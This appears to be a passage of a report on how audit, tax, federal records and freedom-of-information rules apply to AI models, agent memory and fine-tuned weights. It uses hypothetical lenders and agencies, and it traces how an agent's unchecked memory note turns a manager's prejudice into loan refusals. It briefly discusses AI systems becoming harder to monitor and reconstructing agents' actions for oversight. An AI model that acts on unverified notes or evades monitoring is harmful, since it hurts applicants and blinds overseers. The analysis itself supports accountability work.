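The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires audit evidence to be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). An auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. When the company supplies the information, the auditor must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. Answers from the company's staff are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion, and a model's explanation of its own figure is unlikely to be enough either.

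Auditors must also document their own work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to tell from the working papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. Accounting estimates need fuller papers because they involve more judgement. The audit firm must keep the papers for seven years. If something is later found to be missing from them, an oral explanation alone is not enough.

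This test applies to the auditor's reasoning, not the lender's. The papers might record that the auditor ran a particular version of the model on 500 loans and got the same result as the lender each time. A stranger could follow that without knowing why the model rated any loan as it did. The auditor must identify what it inspected but doesn't have to keep a copy of the weights. If the lender later deletes them, an inspector can read about the run but can't repeat it.

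The lender has its own duties under section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, reprinted in the Federal Reserve's *Periodical and Other Reports*. A public company must keep books, records and accounts that accurately reflect its transactions "in reasonable detail". It must also have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance, among other things, that it records transactions well enough to prepare proper financial statements. The detail and assurance are reasonable if they would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs.

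In *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd* (1983), the federal court for the Northern District of Georgia took "records" to cover "virtually any tangible embodiment of information" that a company makes or keeps. A file of model weights would fit that description. But the duty to keep accurate books concerns transactions, and the lender's ledger can show every loan and payment correctly whatever the model does. An unexplained reserve is more likely to breach the duty to have adequate controls.

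World-Wide, a coin dealer, had breached both duties. Its staff wrote no source documents for the coins they bought or sold, so it was virtually impossible to tell whether an item had made a profit. The court didn't require proof of intent, but it accepted that controls need not cost more than they are worth. By that standard, the lender could probably use a model it can't fully explain, but it would struggle to defend one it had never tested.

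### A loss reserve of $15 million

Suppose on 31 December 2026 the lender has 50,000 loans of $20,000 each, all due within a year, and loses 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults. A fine-tuned model reads each borrower's file and estimates the probability of default. The version in use until October gave an average of 3%, which would make the reserve 50,000 × $20,000 × 0.03 × 0.6 = $18 million. The lender then retrained the model, and the new version gives an average of 2.5%, which makes the reserve $15 million. Retraining therefore added $3 million to the year's profit before tax.

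The PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can combine. They can test the company's process, make their own estimate, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts. The first two would allow the following checks.

| Item | What the auditor can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Loan data | Compare it with contracts and bank statements | Whether the model used it sensibly |
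| Model version | Check that the file that ran on 31 December is the one the lender approved | Whether that version is any good |
| Each borrower's probability | Run the same version on the same files | Why a borrower got 6% and not 2% |
| Arithmetic | Recalculate the total | Nothing |
| Total reserve | Estimate it separately from past default rates | Which figure is right if the two differ |

The version check is easy if the auditor can get the files. A standard program computes a short code, called a hash, from each file, and the codes for two versions will differ if even one weight is different. If an outside provider runs the model, the auditor may need a report from the provider's own auditor instead.

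The auditor can also compare the estimate with later defaults. If borrowers default at an even pace, the old version's rate implies about 250 defaults by the end of February and the new version's about 208. If the new rate were right, chance alone would seldom produce more than 240, so 250 actual defaults would be good evidence that $15 million is too low. This assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession, and the auditor must also allow for any change in conditions since December.

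The comparison works only for large groups. If 300 of the borrowers have the same employer, the two rates predict 1.5 and 1.25 defaults among them by the end of February, which are too close for any result to show which rate is right. The model could be badly wrong about that workforce without visibly affecting the total. Such an error would matter a great deal to the rejected applicant but hardly at all to an investor.

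An auditor can test the model over a longer period by using loans from earlier years, because the lender already knows which borrowers repaid. But the auditor should use only loans that the lender kept out of the training data, since the model may have memorised the outcomes of the others.

None of these checks explains the lower reserve. AS 2501 requires the auditor to find out why a company changed its method and whether the change was appropriate. The lender can explain why it retrained the model, perhaps to include another year of repayments, but that doesn't explain the $3 million. The auditor must also identify the most important assumptions and judge whether the company has a reasonable basis for them. In a spreadsheet, one cell might contain the assumption that unemployment will stay at 5%. The model may have learned an equivalent assumption that nobody wrote down. Changing one detail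 of a borrower's file at a time, as the applicant's expert might, only shows which details affect the model's output.

A human estimate can be just as opaque. A credit committee that settles on $15 million may have thought of its reasons afterwards. Still, the auditor can check those reasons against the facts and ask why the committee rejected $18 million.

An auditor who can't assess how a lender's model reached a figure may still be able to give a clean opinion on the accounts by relying on a separate estimate and later defaults. The unexplained model is a bigger obstacle to the opinion on internal controls that larger public companies also need. PCAOB's *AS 2201* doesn't allow an auditor to conclude that a control works just because the accounts contain no errors. The auditor has to test the control directly, and must withdraw or decline to give an opinion if restrictions prevent the necessary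 work.

### What retraining undoes

Suppose the lender also uses the model as an automated control, to flag loans whose recorded risk looks too low. Fully automated controls don't generally break down through human error, so AS 2201 lets auditors test them once to set a baseline. In later years the auditor can rely on the control without repeating the test, as long as the control hasn't changed and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work.

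The PCAOB cautions that a control may depend on tables and parameters as well as on the program, giving the example of an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. A model's weights play the same role. Retraining replaces the weights but can leave the surrounding program untouched. The change would then not appear in a report of when programmers last compiled the software, which auditors may use as evidence that nothing has changed.

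Retraining ends the baseline and is harder to audit than an ordinary software update. A programmer who edits one rule can say which loans it affects, and the auditor can test that rule. After retraining, the result for any loan may have changed, so the auditor has to test the whole control again. A lender that retrains every week could need 52 baselines a year. It would do better to test each new version on a fixed set of loans with known outcomes, kept out of training, and reject any version that does badly. The auditor could then test that procedure instead of every version.

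Even if a model's weights are frozen, a new note or document can change its answers if the model also reads an agent's memory or a retrieval store. The PCAOB regards purchased software as well suited to baselines when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the source code. A model on a provider's servers is different if the provider can update it without the lender's involvement.

### Recent guidance

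Neither AS 1105 nor AS 2501 has separate rules for AI models. The PCAOB has amended its evidence standard to deal with auditors' use of technology, and the SEC notes that the amendments emphasise controls over information technology. The amendments cover financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so they would apply to the lender's 2026 accounts. In a 2025 *Audit Focus* on estimates, PCAOB staff warned that auditors can anchor on management's figure and give too little weight to evidence against it. This seems a real danger when the figure comes from a model, because the output looks precise and may be the only detailed estimate anyone has.

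The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, published more specific advice in October 2026. It covers companies' use of AI in their financial reporting or controls, as well as auditors' own use (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*). It advises auditors to establish early in an audit how far the company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). It also discusses how AI differs from standard automation and how that affects the auditor's assessment of risk. Indirect use matters because, for example, a note the lending agent wrote while assessing applications could later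 influence the reserve.

### Keeping a model for the tax inspector

A lender's reserve usually doesn't immediately affect its US tax bill, because most lenders can deduct a bad loan only once it becomes worthless. An insurer's reserve for unpaid claims does reduce its taxable income, so suppose an insurer uses the same kind of model.

Revenue Procedure 98-25, which the IRS published as *Automated records* (1998), sets out how companies must keep computer records for tax. It applies to companies with assets of at least $10 million and to some smaller ones, such as those whose computations nobody could reasonably check without a computer. It covers "machine-sensible" records, which it defines as "data in an electronic format that is intended for use by a computer". A model's weights fit this definition, which doesn't require that a person be able to read the data.

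The insurer might object that its model isn't part of its accounting system. The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 1210028* (2012) rejects a similar objection on the ground that the data only has to be material to tax. The advice isn't a precedent, so a court could disagree.

A company usually doesn't have to keep the program that created its records if the records remain usable without it. The IRS makes an exception when the program is necessary for a tax computation, and gives insurers' loss reserves as an example. An insurer would therefore find it hard to justify deleting the version of the model that set its year-end reserve. An insurer's loss records for any year include those for the previous seven years, so it might have to keep eight versions in working order. The SEC's rules for brokerages impose no comparable general duty to keep a model.

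Saving the file may not be enough, because nobody can run the insurer's adapter if it works only with a closed model that the provider has retired. The insurer would then have to notify the IRS promptly and propose a way to restore the record. It must also document and date changes to its systems, presumably including retraining. It can't accept a licence that restricts the IRS's use of the system where it is kept, so it would need to read its AI provider's terms carefully.

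The insurer doesn't have to write down the model's reasons. Its records must support the figures on its tax return and lead back to individual transactions. Beyond that, it needs to keep only the records it creates in the ordinary course of business or to prepare the return.

### The summons for Tax Director

The IRS can also demand material under section 7602 of the tax code, which covers "books, papers, records, or other data". In the 1990s it audited Norwest, a bank group with more than 300 subsidiaries, and issued a summons for Tax Director, the program used to prepare the group's returns. Norwest licensed the program from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which supplied it to about 700 companies. Norwest and Andersen argued that the program was a tool like a calculator. The program stored none of Norwest's figures, which were in separate files that the IRS already had.

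In *United States of America v. Norwest Corporation* (1997), the Eighth Circuit enforced an IRS summons for Tax Director, the program used to prepare Norwest's tax return. The court held that a set of algorithms that arranges a company's financial information and generates its tax return can be a "record" or "other data". The IRS could probably have matched the return to the accounts without the program, but it only had to show that the program might shed some light on the return. Tax Director made some adjustments automatically, and an Andersen employee couldn't remember all of them.

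The case for obtaining the insurer's model is stronger in one respect, because fine-tuning has put some of the insurer's information into the weights. In *Norwest*, the Eighth Circuit also relied on a 1980 Supreme Court decision that the IRS can use its summons power to make someone give a handwriting sample, which doesn't exist until the person writes it. The objection that a model's answer is a new document therefore looks weaker against an IRS summons than against a request under Rule 34. But the Eighth Circuit stressed how broadly courts read the IRS's powers, so *Norwest* doesn't establish that weights are records in an ordinary lawsuit.

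Congress responded in 1998 with section 7612, *Special procedures for summonses for computer software*, which generally bars the IRS from demanding the source code of accounting and tax software. The IRS can still demand the code if it can't reasonably check a figure by consulting the company's records or running the program, identifies the part of the code it needs, and decides that the need outweighs the risk to trade secrets. The bar doesn't cover code that a company developed mainly for its own use, or investigations of tax offences. The only change to the section's wording since then was to the name of an IRS office, in 2019.

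Congress still lets the IRS demand the program itself, subject to safeguards. The IRS must name in advance everyone who will have access, store the software securely and return it afterwards, and it must not decompile it. In *Scanning Project* (2005), the IRS lawyer Devlin advised that the agency could still rely on *Norwest* to summon custom-built software if it followed these safeguards.

No court appears to have enforced a summons for a model's weights. Weights don't fit the definition of source code, which a programmer writes in a language that trained people can understand. They are closer to executable code, which a computer loads and uses directly, or to the data that such code needs. Either way, section 7612 wouldn't bar the summons. The insurer's training scripts are source code, but if it wrote them for its own use, section 7612 wouldn't protect them either.

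The model's owner might want the weights to count as software, because the safeguards protect software and may not protect data. A court could still impose its own conditions, as the trial judge did in *Norwest*. Studying the weights' internal structure does not seem to count as decompiling, because decompiling means reconstructing source code and the weights never had any. The owner might argue otherwise, but an examiner could avoid the argument by asking only for a working copy of the version that set the reserve, with its inputs and settings, and running it.

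The IRS might still not learn why the model produced that reserve. But in a US tax dispute, the company generally has to prove it was entitled to a deduction. If the insurer's model raised the reserve by $3 million and the insurer can't support the increase, it may lose the deduction. That risk is probably a better reason to keep a proper explanation than any record-keeping rule.

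## Do government records and freedom-of-information laws cover it?

Government agencies also make decisions that affect people's money and rights, and US law gives outsiders two main ways to check on them. The Federal Records Act sets out what federal agencies must write down and keep. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request their records without suing or giving a reason.

Suppose the events at the invented lender also happen at a federal agency that lends to people whose homes have flooded. On 3 March a manager tells the loan officers' shared AI agent that people from a certain town exaggerate their losses. On 1 April the agent's note becomes a summary, "applicants from this town: losses often inflated", which omits the manager's name. On 1 June a contractor fine-tunes a model on the agent's transcripts. On 10 June the system reads the summary and recommends refusing a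 resident of the town, and an officer signs the refusal.

### The duty to document decisions

The Federal Records Act requires each agency to "make and preserve records containing adequate and proper documentation" of its policies, decisions and essential transactions, among other things. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) oversees agencies' record-keeping. According to its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, agencies must document substantive decisions even when officials reach them orally. This duty to create records goes further than the SEC's rules for brokerages, which mostly leave out speech.

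If the manager had told the loan officers over lunch to start treating the town's claims as inflated, somebody should have written that down, but an idle complaint about the town would not have needed a record. The remark to the agent is hard to classify because the manager may have meant it as a complaint and the agent turned it into something closer to an instruction.

The Act defines a record as recorded information, in any format, that meets two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency does or because of the data in it. So not everything a civil servant writes is a record. The second condition causes most of the difficulty with AI, since agencies can reasonably disagree about what is appropriate to preserve.

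### What the National Archives advises

NARA's *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026) introduced the guidance on 21 August and limited it to the Federal Records Act. NARA starts from the position that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. The material's status depends on factors including whether the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its own systems or controlled it, and whether a legal or business need requires the agency to keep it.

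NARA gives two examples. In one, an employee asks an AI platform early questions for a white paper and leaves the history switched on in case she needs it. Her assignment changes, and she never uses the answers or shows them to anyone, so the material is probably not a record. In the other, a security department suspects an employee of misusing the agency's AI platform. It copies the log of that employee's activity and uses it to investigate, which makes the log a record.

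Before the investigation, the same log was probably not a record, because NARA doesn't think that merely retaining a log inside an AI system makes it one. An agency can delete a non-record without the approved schedule it would need to delete a record, so the log could be gone before anyone has a reason to investigate.

Where the material is stored also matters. NARA says an agency has not necessarily "received" information that an AI system creates and a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use. The guidance is not entirely clear about how much storage location matters. Relying on an AI answer in a decision is one factor that suggests the answer is a record, wherever it is stored. But NARA's list of likely records includes prompts and outputs only if the agency has captured and saved them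 in its own system. If an official relies on a chatbot's analysis without saving it, that factor suggests the analysis is a record, but the list does not include it.

### The agent's notes

NARA seems to have written the guidance with chatbots in mind. The guidance lists five common uses of AI, including summarising documents and preparing first drafts. All five start with a person's request, and the guidance doesn't mention agents that keep a memory.

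Its factors still suggest that the flood agency's merged summary was a record by 10 June. The agent had passed on the manager's view to officers who may never have spoken to the manager, the summary contributed to a refusal, and the agency could read and export it. If the agent reads the summary before making recommendations, the agency is using it, not just leaving it with a provider. The agency would therefore have only a weak argument that it never received the summary, even if the memory is on the provider's servers. The agency may also have "made" the summary, since NARA uses that word for whatever an agency, its employees or its contractors create or record in the course of official duties.

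The original note has less protection. NARA tells agencies they can destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. An agency that took this literally could delete the note on 1 April, and with it perhaps the only trace of the manager, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to document decisions. The rule makes more sense for something like a rough data file, where the final version contains everything that mattered. The flood agency should keep both the note and the later record.

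A memory that only one officer uses is closer to the uncirculated rough notes and private calendars that NARA treats as personal files. It would be harder to call the memory personal once the officer had relied on it to refuse someone a loan.

### The agency's fine-tuned model

NARA gives clearer advice about models than the SEC does. Commercial software such as Gemini or ChatGPT is not a record if the agency hasn't significantly modified it. A model is likely to be a record if it was written by or for the agency, or if it is a commercial product the agency has modified so much that "the coding is unique".

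Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into either group. The flood agency's adapter is probably a federal record, even though the commercial model it modifies is not, because the contractor made the adapter for the agency. The agency could argue that its code is the same as everyone else's, since fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the program that runs them. But NARA lists models separately from code. The agency could also argue that an adapter with 20 million parameters is tiny compared with the commercial model, but the adapter is still a significant modification because it changes who gets a loan.

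If so, the agency can delete the adapter only under an approved schedule. NARA's general schedules cover software that agencies develop in-house, including algorithms, and may cover the adapter too.

NARA treats such a model as a record because of who made it, not because anyone can read what it learned. An unmodified commercial model is not a record, even though it contains far more information. The guidance therefore gives little support to the argument that the manager's remark is itself recorded in the weights.

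The training data may be the best-protected copy of the remark. NARA considers copies of agency records used to train AI likely to be records too. Its general schedules do not cover bodies of data that an agency manages solely for training, so an agency must get its own schedule approved before deleting such data. The flood agency captured its raw transcripts and put them to official use when it collected them in June and had a contractor build an official tool from them. This counts against any objection that the transcripts were never records. The argument would be different for data that the government doesn't own. For example, NARA treats a purchased dataset that an agency must return to the seller after training as a non-record.

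### Avoiding scrutiny by not keeping records

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their dealings with AI "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". This could happen at the flood agency. Suppose an officer asks a chatbot on a provider's platform whether the town's claims look inflated, reads the answer and refuses the loan. The file shows only the refusal and an official reason for it. The conversation stays with the provider until it expires, and a congressional committee that requests the file a year later cannot tell that the officer consulted a chatbot.

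In a social media post, Chris Marcum (2026) similarly read the guidance to mean that prompts are federal records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems. Marcum also noted that the public apparently had no opportunity to comment.

The Archives also has a reasonable case. Congress wrote the two-part definition, and the Archives can't drop the second part. Nobody expects officials to file every rough note, and a question typed into a chatbot and then forgotten is similar. The volume is also very large. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that AI had more than 3.4 million users across government in May 2026. If each typed ten prompts on a working day, that would be 34 million possible records a day.

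Every record needs a retention period, and staff may have to search for and review it when somebody requests it. Agencies already struggle to handle these requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, by the lawyer Adam Marshall, reports that people submitted 1.7 million FOIA requests in the last fiscal year, the most ever and a million more than a decade earlier. It also reports that the backlog reached an all-time high in fiscal 2025.

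This justifies throwing away questions that nobody used. It is a much weaker reason to treat a conversation differently because a vendor holds it, since where a chat is stored doesn't affect how much it mattered. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* describes a case in which a North Carolina appeals court rejected a similar argument under that state's public records law. A city claimed that a survey was not a public record because it was on a contractor's website and the city had only a link. The court thought this reading would create "a clear path to hide huge swaths of governmental work". Its ruling doesn't bind federal agencies, but the concern applies to them too.

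NARA could also answer Ramzanali and Mullins by pointing to the Act's duty to create records. An agency that deletes a chat must still adequately document its decisions, and a good written explanation would be more useful to Congress than a hundred pages of prompts. But the guidance concentrates on when existing AI material counts as a record, and offers little on when an agency must write down what an AI system contributed. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* notes that each agency is ultimately responsible for deciding what falls under the law. An agency therefore makes the first judgement on whether material that might expose its own decisions counts as a record.

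A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, applies to the president. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of President Trump's use of AI.

### Is prompting a model a search?

FOIA gives people access to records that an agency already has, so it is narrower than Rule 34, which covers stored data whether or not anyone would call it a record. NARA's guidance interprets only the Federal Records Act, so its labels don't settle what FOIA covers. If a log that NARA would call a non-record still exists when a request arrives, the requester can argue that it is an agency record under FOIA, and the agency has to show that it isn't. The requester's main problem is that the agency may have deleted the log before the request arrived.

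Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, requested the instructions that agencies gave to AI systems and the outputs they received. The Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it had used AI in repealing guidance documents. Material on a vendor's servers could be harder to get. In EPIC's *FedScoop* (2024), the lawyer Enid Zhou questioned whether an agency could search such records when answering a request. She was commenting on a clause between the Department of Homeland Security and OpenAI that referred to the company's own record and storage processes.

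An agency does not have to create a new record for a requester or answer questions, so it matters whether querying a computer system counts as searching for a record or creating one. The leading discussion is the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ* (2021). A journalism organisation had asked the federal firearms agency, ATF, how many guns it had traced to former police ownership in each year since 2006. ATF had never compiled the figures, and argued that producing them from its database would mean creating a record.

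The appeals court disagreed. It compared a database query to going through a filing cabinet, and held that selecting or arranging data the agency already has doesn't create a record, even if nobody has seen the result before. The judges feared that FOIA might otherwise become "a nullity in the digital age". They relied partly on a 1996 amendment that defines a search as a review of records "manually or by automated means". But they sent the case back to the trial court because they could not tell whether ATF's database could produce the figures through a reasonable search or whether someone would have to do more significant analysis.

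In a second case, the immigration agency ICE linked its database tables by each person's Alien Number, which FOIA exempts from disclosure (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2023). ICE gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) the tables with those numbers blacked out, so nobody could tell which entries belonged to the same person. The ACLU asked for neutral identifiers instead. A trial court refused the request because the ACLU wanted information about the database's contents rather than the contents themselves, according to the Department of Justice's *ACLU Immigrants’ Rts. Project v. ICE* (2021).

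The Second Circuit reversed that decision in 2023, holding that replacing the numbers created no new records. It also held that an agency can't make an exempt record the only "key" to other records, according to the court's summary in LexisNexis' *CA2 on FOIA* (2023).

These cases largely cover retrieval stores and agent memory. If the flood agency's staff use an AI assistant to find passages in a store, using it to find them for a requester is a search, because the passages already exist. The agency could not reasonably refuse on the ground that only its confidential software can find them, though the Second Circuit tied its ruling to the facts of that case. The rejected resident could also ask how many applicants from each town the agency had refused. If the database has fields for town and outcome, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning covers that count. The count could reveal a rule against one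 town even if no notes or transcripts remained.

FOIA is much harder to apply to the weights, because a US court would probably treat a model's answer as a new record. The Ninth Circuit made its ruling depend on the "relevant information and data fields" already existing in the database. A model has no such fields, and its answer may combine things it learned in ways that no document ever did. Asking the model why the town's applicants do badly also looks a lot like asking the agency a question, which FOIA doesn't oblige the agency to answer. A requester could still argue that a prompt is an automated search of a file the agency already has, and that FOIA covers information in any electronic format.

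The resident could instead request the adapter file, which certainly exists. The agency might then withhold it under FOIA's exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy. Even if the agency released the file, the resident would need a copy of the commercial model to run it.

### The European test

In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice drew the line between searching and creating in a different place. The rules it applied give access to documents held by EU institutions and define a document as any content "whatever its medium". Rainer Typke had taken the EU's recruitment tests and asked for a table showing how candidates had answered each question and in which language, with codes replacing the candidates' identities and the content of the questions. The recruitment office replied that no such table existed.

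The court held that information counts as an existing document if people can extract it by ordinary use of preprogrammed search tools, even if nobody has ever displayed it in that form. It is a new document if getting it would require a substantial investment or a change to the database or the available search tools. Typke lost because his table needed new queries in SQL, a database language. An American court might well have ruled for him, because the data was already there and he had asked for much the same substitution of codes that the ACLU later won.

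Anne Friel, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, criticises the ruling in *Judgment on access to information contained in electronic databases* and treats it as a sign that the EU's transparency rules are becoming obsolete. Typke had complained in court that institutions could hide information by dividing it up so that no preprogrammed query would find it. The judges replied that their test would, in principle, give the public the same information that staff can access.

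AI assistants could make this test easier for requesters to meet than it was in 2017. If an institution has installed an assistant that writes SQL queries from plain-language requests, an official could produce Typke's table in a minute without programming anything. Typke could argue that the assistant is an available search tool and that the table is therefore an existing document. The institution would reply that the court meant standardised operations, whereas an assistant writes a new query each time. Typke would have the better argument, because the court was mainly concerned with how much work the extraction would take and whether staff could do it themselves.

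The same argument is weaker for weights. *Typke* concerned information "contained" in a database, so a requester would have to show that the answer was contained in the model and not made up. If the requester could show this, the European test might be easier to satisfy than the American one, since asking a model a question takes no substantial investment and the European test does not depend on data fields.

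### British rules on prompts

The UK's Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to information, which it defines as "information recorded in any form". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, published advice on AI in May 2026. The advice applies to all public authorities subject to the Act, according to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026).

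The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* gives simpler advice than NARA does. If staff use AI for work, the Act covers both their prompts and the information the AI generates. If the tool keeps past conversations, they are recorded information, and an authority that receives a relevant request must search the tool. The ICO makes no exception for unused answers or for chats that have stayed on a vendor's platform, and inaccurate output is not exempt. The ICO also tells authorities to move official information from the tool into their own records systems, with suitable retention periods.

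The British and American advice mostly covers different duties, since the ICO explains what an authority must search and NARA explains what an agency must keep. A British request would clearly cover the loan officer's conversation with a chatbot for as long as the tool retained it, though the conversation might not be released. *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (May 2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records the refusal of a request for ministers' conversations with AI chatbots.

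British authorities don't have to create information, but they may "hold" an answer that nobody has put together yet. The ICO's *Determining whether we hold information* explains that an authority usually holds an answer if it has the "building blocks" and can assemble them without much skill or judgement. For example, a tribunal decided that the Ministry of Justice held the number of claims certain court officials had struck out, even though staff would have had to go through thousands of files to count them. But a hospital trust did not hold figures on whether operations had been "successful", because someone with medical expertise would have had to decide that for each patient.

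The First-tier Tribunal applied this distinction again in *Hebden Royd Town Council v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). A council that owns a cinema had experimented with showing some films soon after their release. A councillor asked for the financial analysis of the results, but the council had never done one. The ICO at first ordered disclosure because the council had the building blocks for the analysis, but changed its position during the appeal. The tribunal ruled for the council in June 2026. It found that deciding whether the experiment had raised revenue would take more than mechanical calculation, and that the conclusion could depend on the professional opinion of whoever did the work.

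A British version of the flood agency would therefore hold the number of refusals in each town, even if nobody had added them up. It is less likely to hold the reason its model treats one town badly. The model's weights are recorded, unlike what is in a manager's head, which the ICO expressly excludes. But the ICO also asks whether anyone with similar skills would get the same result from the same raw data. Two competent experts could question the same model in different ways and find different reasons, which suggests that each would be creating new information. The requester would have a better case if the model output the manager's exact words whenever anyone asked about the town.

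## Can anyone reconstruct what an AI agent knew when it acted?

Examiners, courts and people who request records can each obtain some of the information an AI system holds. To explain a single decision, an investigator has to put that information together as it stood when the agent acted. On 10 June, the hypothetical lender's agent "knew" only the text in its context window and whatever its model had learned in training.

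Governments and AI developers increasingly have to reconstruct what an AI agent knew when it acted. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats understanding an incident after it happens as part of overseeing an agent, and mentions that one incident occurred during the institute's own testing.

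### How a remark gets into a decision

In a common design, software gives a model the transcript of a session and asks it to pick out anything worth keeping. Few systems then check whether a new note is true or who had authority to add it. Ding and colleagues call this check "the missing gate". The lender's agent therefore saved the manager's opinion about one employer's staff in the same form as a verified fact.

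The merge on 1 April then dropped the manager's name. This would probably not lower the agent's score on memory tests. Ding and colleagues found that a summary can lose an exact name or date and still score well on overall recall.

An agent with many notes can't read them all before every decision. If the notes are files in a folder, the agent can open the ones that look relevant. Other systems give each note a score and pass only the highest-scoring ones to the model. Suppose the lender's software passes on the top five, using this formula:

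score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.2 × recency + 0.2 × importance

Similarity measures how close the note's embedding is to that of the application. Recency starts at 1 and halves every 30 days. Importance is a rating that the model gave the note when it wrote it. Each runs from 0 to 1. On 10 June, the memory contains two lines about the employer:

| Line in memory | Written | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Score |
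|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "applicants from this employer: higher risk" | 1 April | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "all 14 loans to this employer's staff repaid on time in May" | 1 June | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If four other notes score between 0.60 and 0.74, the agent reads the old warning but not the newer repayments. Ding and colleagues describe the general risk that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval. Merging also made the warning look newer than it was, because the software counts from 1 April. The manager spoke on 3 March, which would have given the original note a recency of 0.10.

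An investigator with the complete memory might wrongly conclude that the agent had weighed the repayments against the warning. A copy of the memory shows only what the agent could have read. To find out what it did read, the investigator needs a log of the lines the software selected, or enough information to recalculate the scores.

Forgetting can also mislead an investigator, because a system may stop retrieving a note without erasing it. A note that no longer appears in the agent's answers may still be in storage, where the investigator could find it. Its presence there would alarm a customer who had asked the lender to delete it.

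All of this assumes that the agent's memory is stored as text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts for AISI, reported in May that current AI systems do store their memories this way. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't interpret, or keep updating their weights between sessions. The lender's fine-tuning on 1 June also changed the agent's weights, but only once and on a known date. If the agent updated its weights every night, the investigator would need a copy of the weights it was using when it acted.

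### 10 June from prompts and outputs alone

Suppose an investigator starts work on 1 September and the lender has kept only prompts and outputs. The loan officer typed "Assess this application", and the agent recommended refusal, citing a short credit history. The applicant does have a short credit history, so nothing looks wrong.

Before the officer's three words reached the model, the lender's software added standing instructions, the five lines from memory, the application and passages from the credit policy. A company that says it keeps prompts may mean the user's words or the whole assembled input, and here only the assembled input contains the line about the employer. The provider's log probably held the whole input, but it expired on 10 July.

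| What the investigator needs | What it would show | What the lender has on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and adapter | Which weights produced the answer | Perhaps a product name |
| Standing instructions and settings | How the lender had told the agent to assess loans | The current ones |
| Memory as of 10 June | What the agent could have read | The current memory, after more merges |
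| Notes and passages retrieved | What the agent did read | Nothing |
| Tool calls and their results | What it looked up, such as a credit report | Nothing |
| Written reasoning | The considerations it put into words | Nothing |
| Output | What it recommended | The full text |

An administrator who exports an agent's memory on 1 September gets the notes as they stood that day, which may have changed since the agent acted. The earlier notes can be recovered only if the product's version history goes back far enough, and Anthropic's may not.

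The investigator could submit the application again, but by then the agent will have merged its notes again, the credit report will have changed, and the lender may have retrained the model. A second refusal wouldn't show why the first one happened. Nor would an approval, since it could mean either that the line about the employer never mattered or that it is no longer in the agent's memory.

### The same decision with better records

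Now suppose that since January the lender has used an append-only memory, in which a change adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Each entry has a date and a link to its source. The lender also saves every adapter and logs the full input to each decision. The investigator can trace the line about the employer in three steps:

1. The log for 10 June lists entry 240, "applicants from this employer: higher risk", among the five lines the agent read.
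2. Entry 240, dated 1 April, links to entry 101, one of the notes that the merge combined.
3. Entry 101, dated 3 March, links to a message in a transcript, which carries the manager's login.

This takes a few minutes and produces a name, which the applicant's lawyer could otherwise get only by questioning the lender's staff under oath.

The links don't show whether the line affected the decision. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it. They point out that a false note can cause an action while supporting nothing. Evidence can also support a conclusion without influencing it. The agent may have read the line and refused the loan entirely because of the short credit history.

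The saved records make it possible to test this. The investigator runs the 10 June application many times with the same model, instructions, credit report and memory lines, then just as often with entry 240 removed. The investigator can also try the model that the lender used in May, before the fine-tuning. Suppose 100 runs of each produce these refusals:

| | With entry 240 | Without entry 240 |
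|---|---|---|
| June model | 83 | 46 |
| May model | 60 | 25 |

Removing the line prevents 37 refusals in 100 with the June model, far more than chance would explain. The June model also refuses more often than the May model when the line is absent. The fine-tuning might have made it stricter with everybody, regardless of employer. To find out, the investigator can remove the line, change the employer's name in the application and run it again. If refusals by the June model drop from 46 to about 25, the weights also contain information about this employer.

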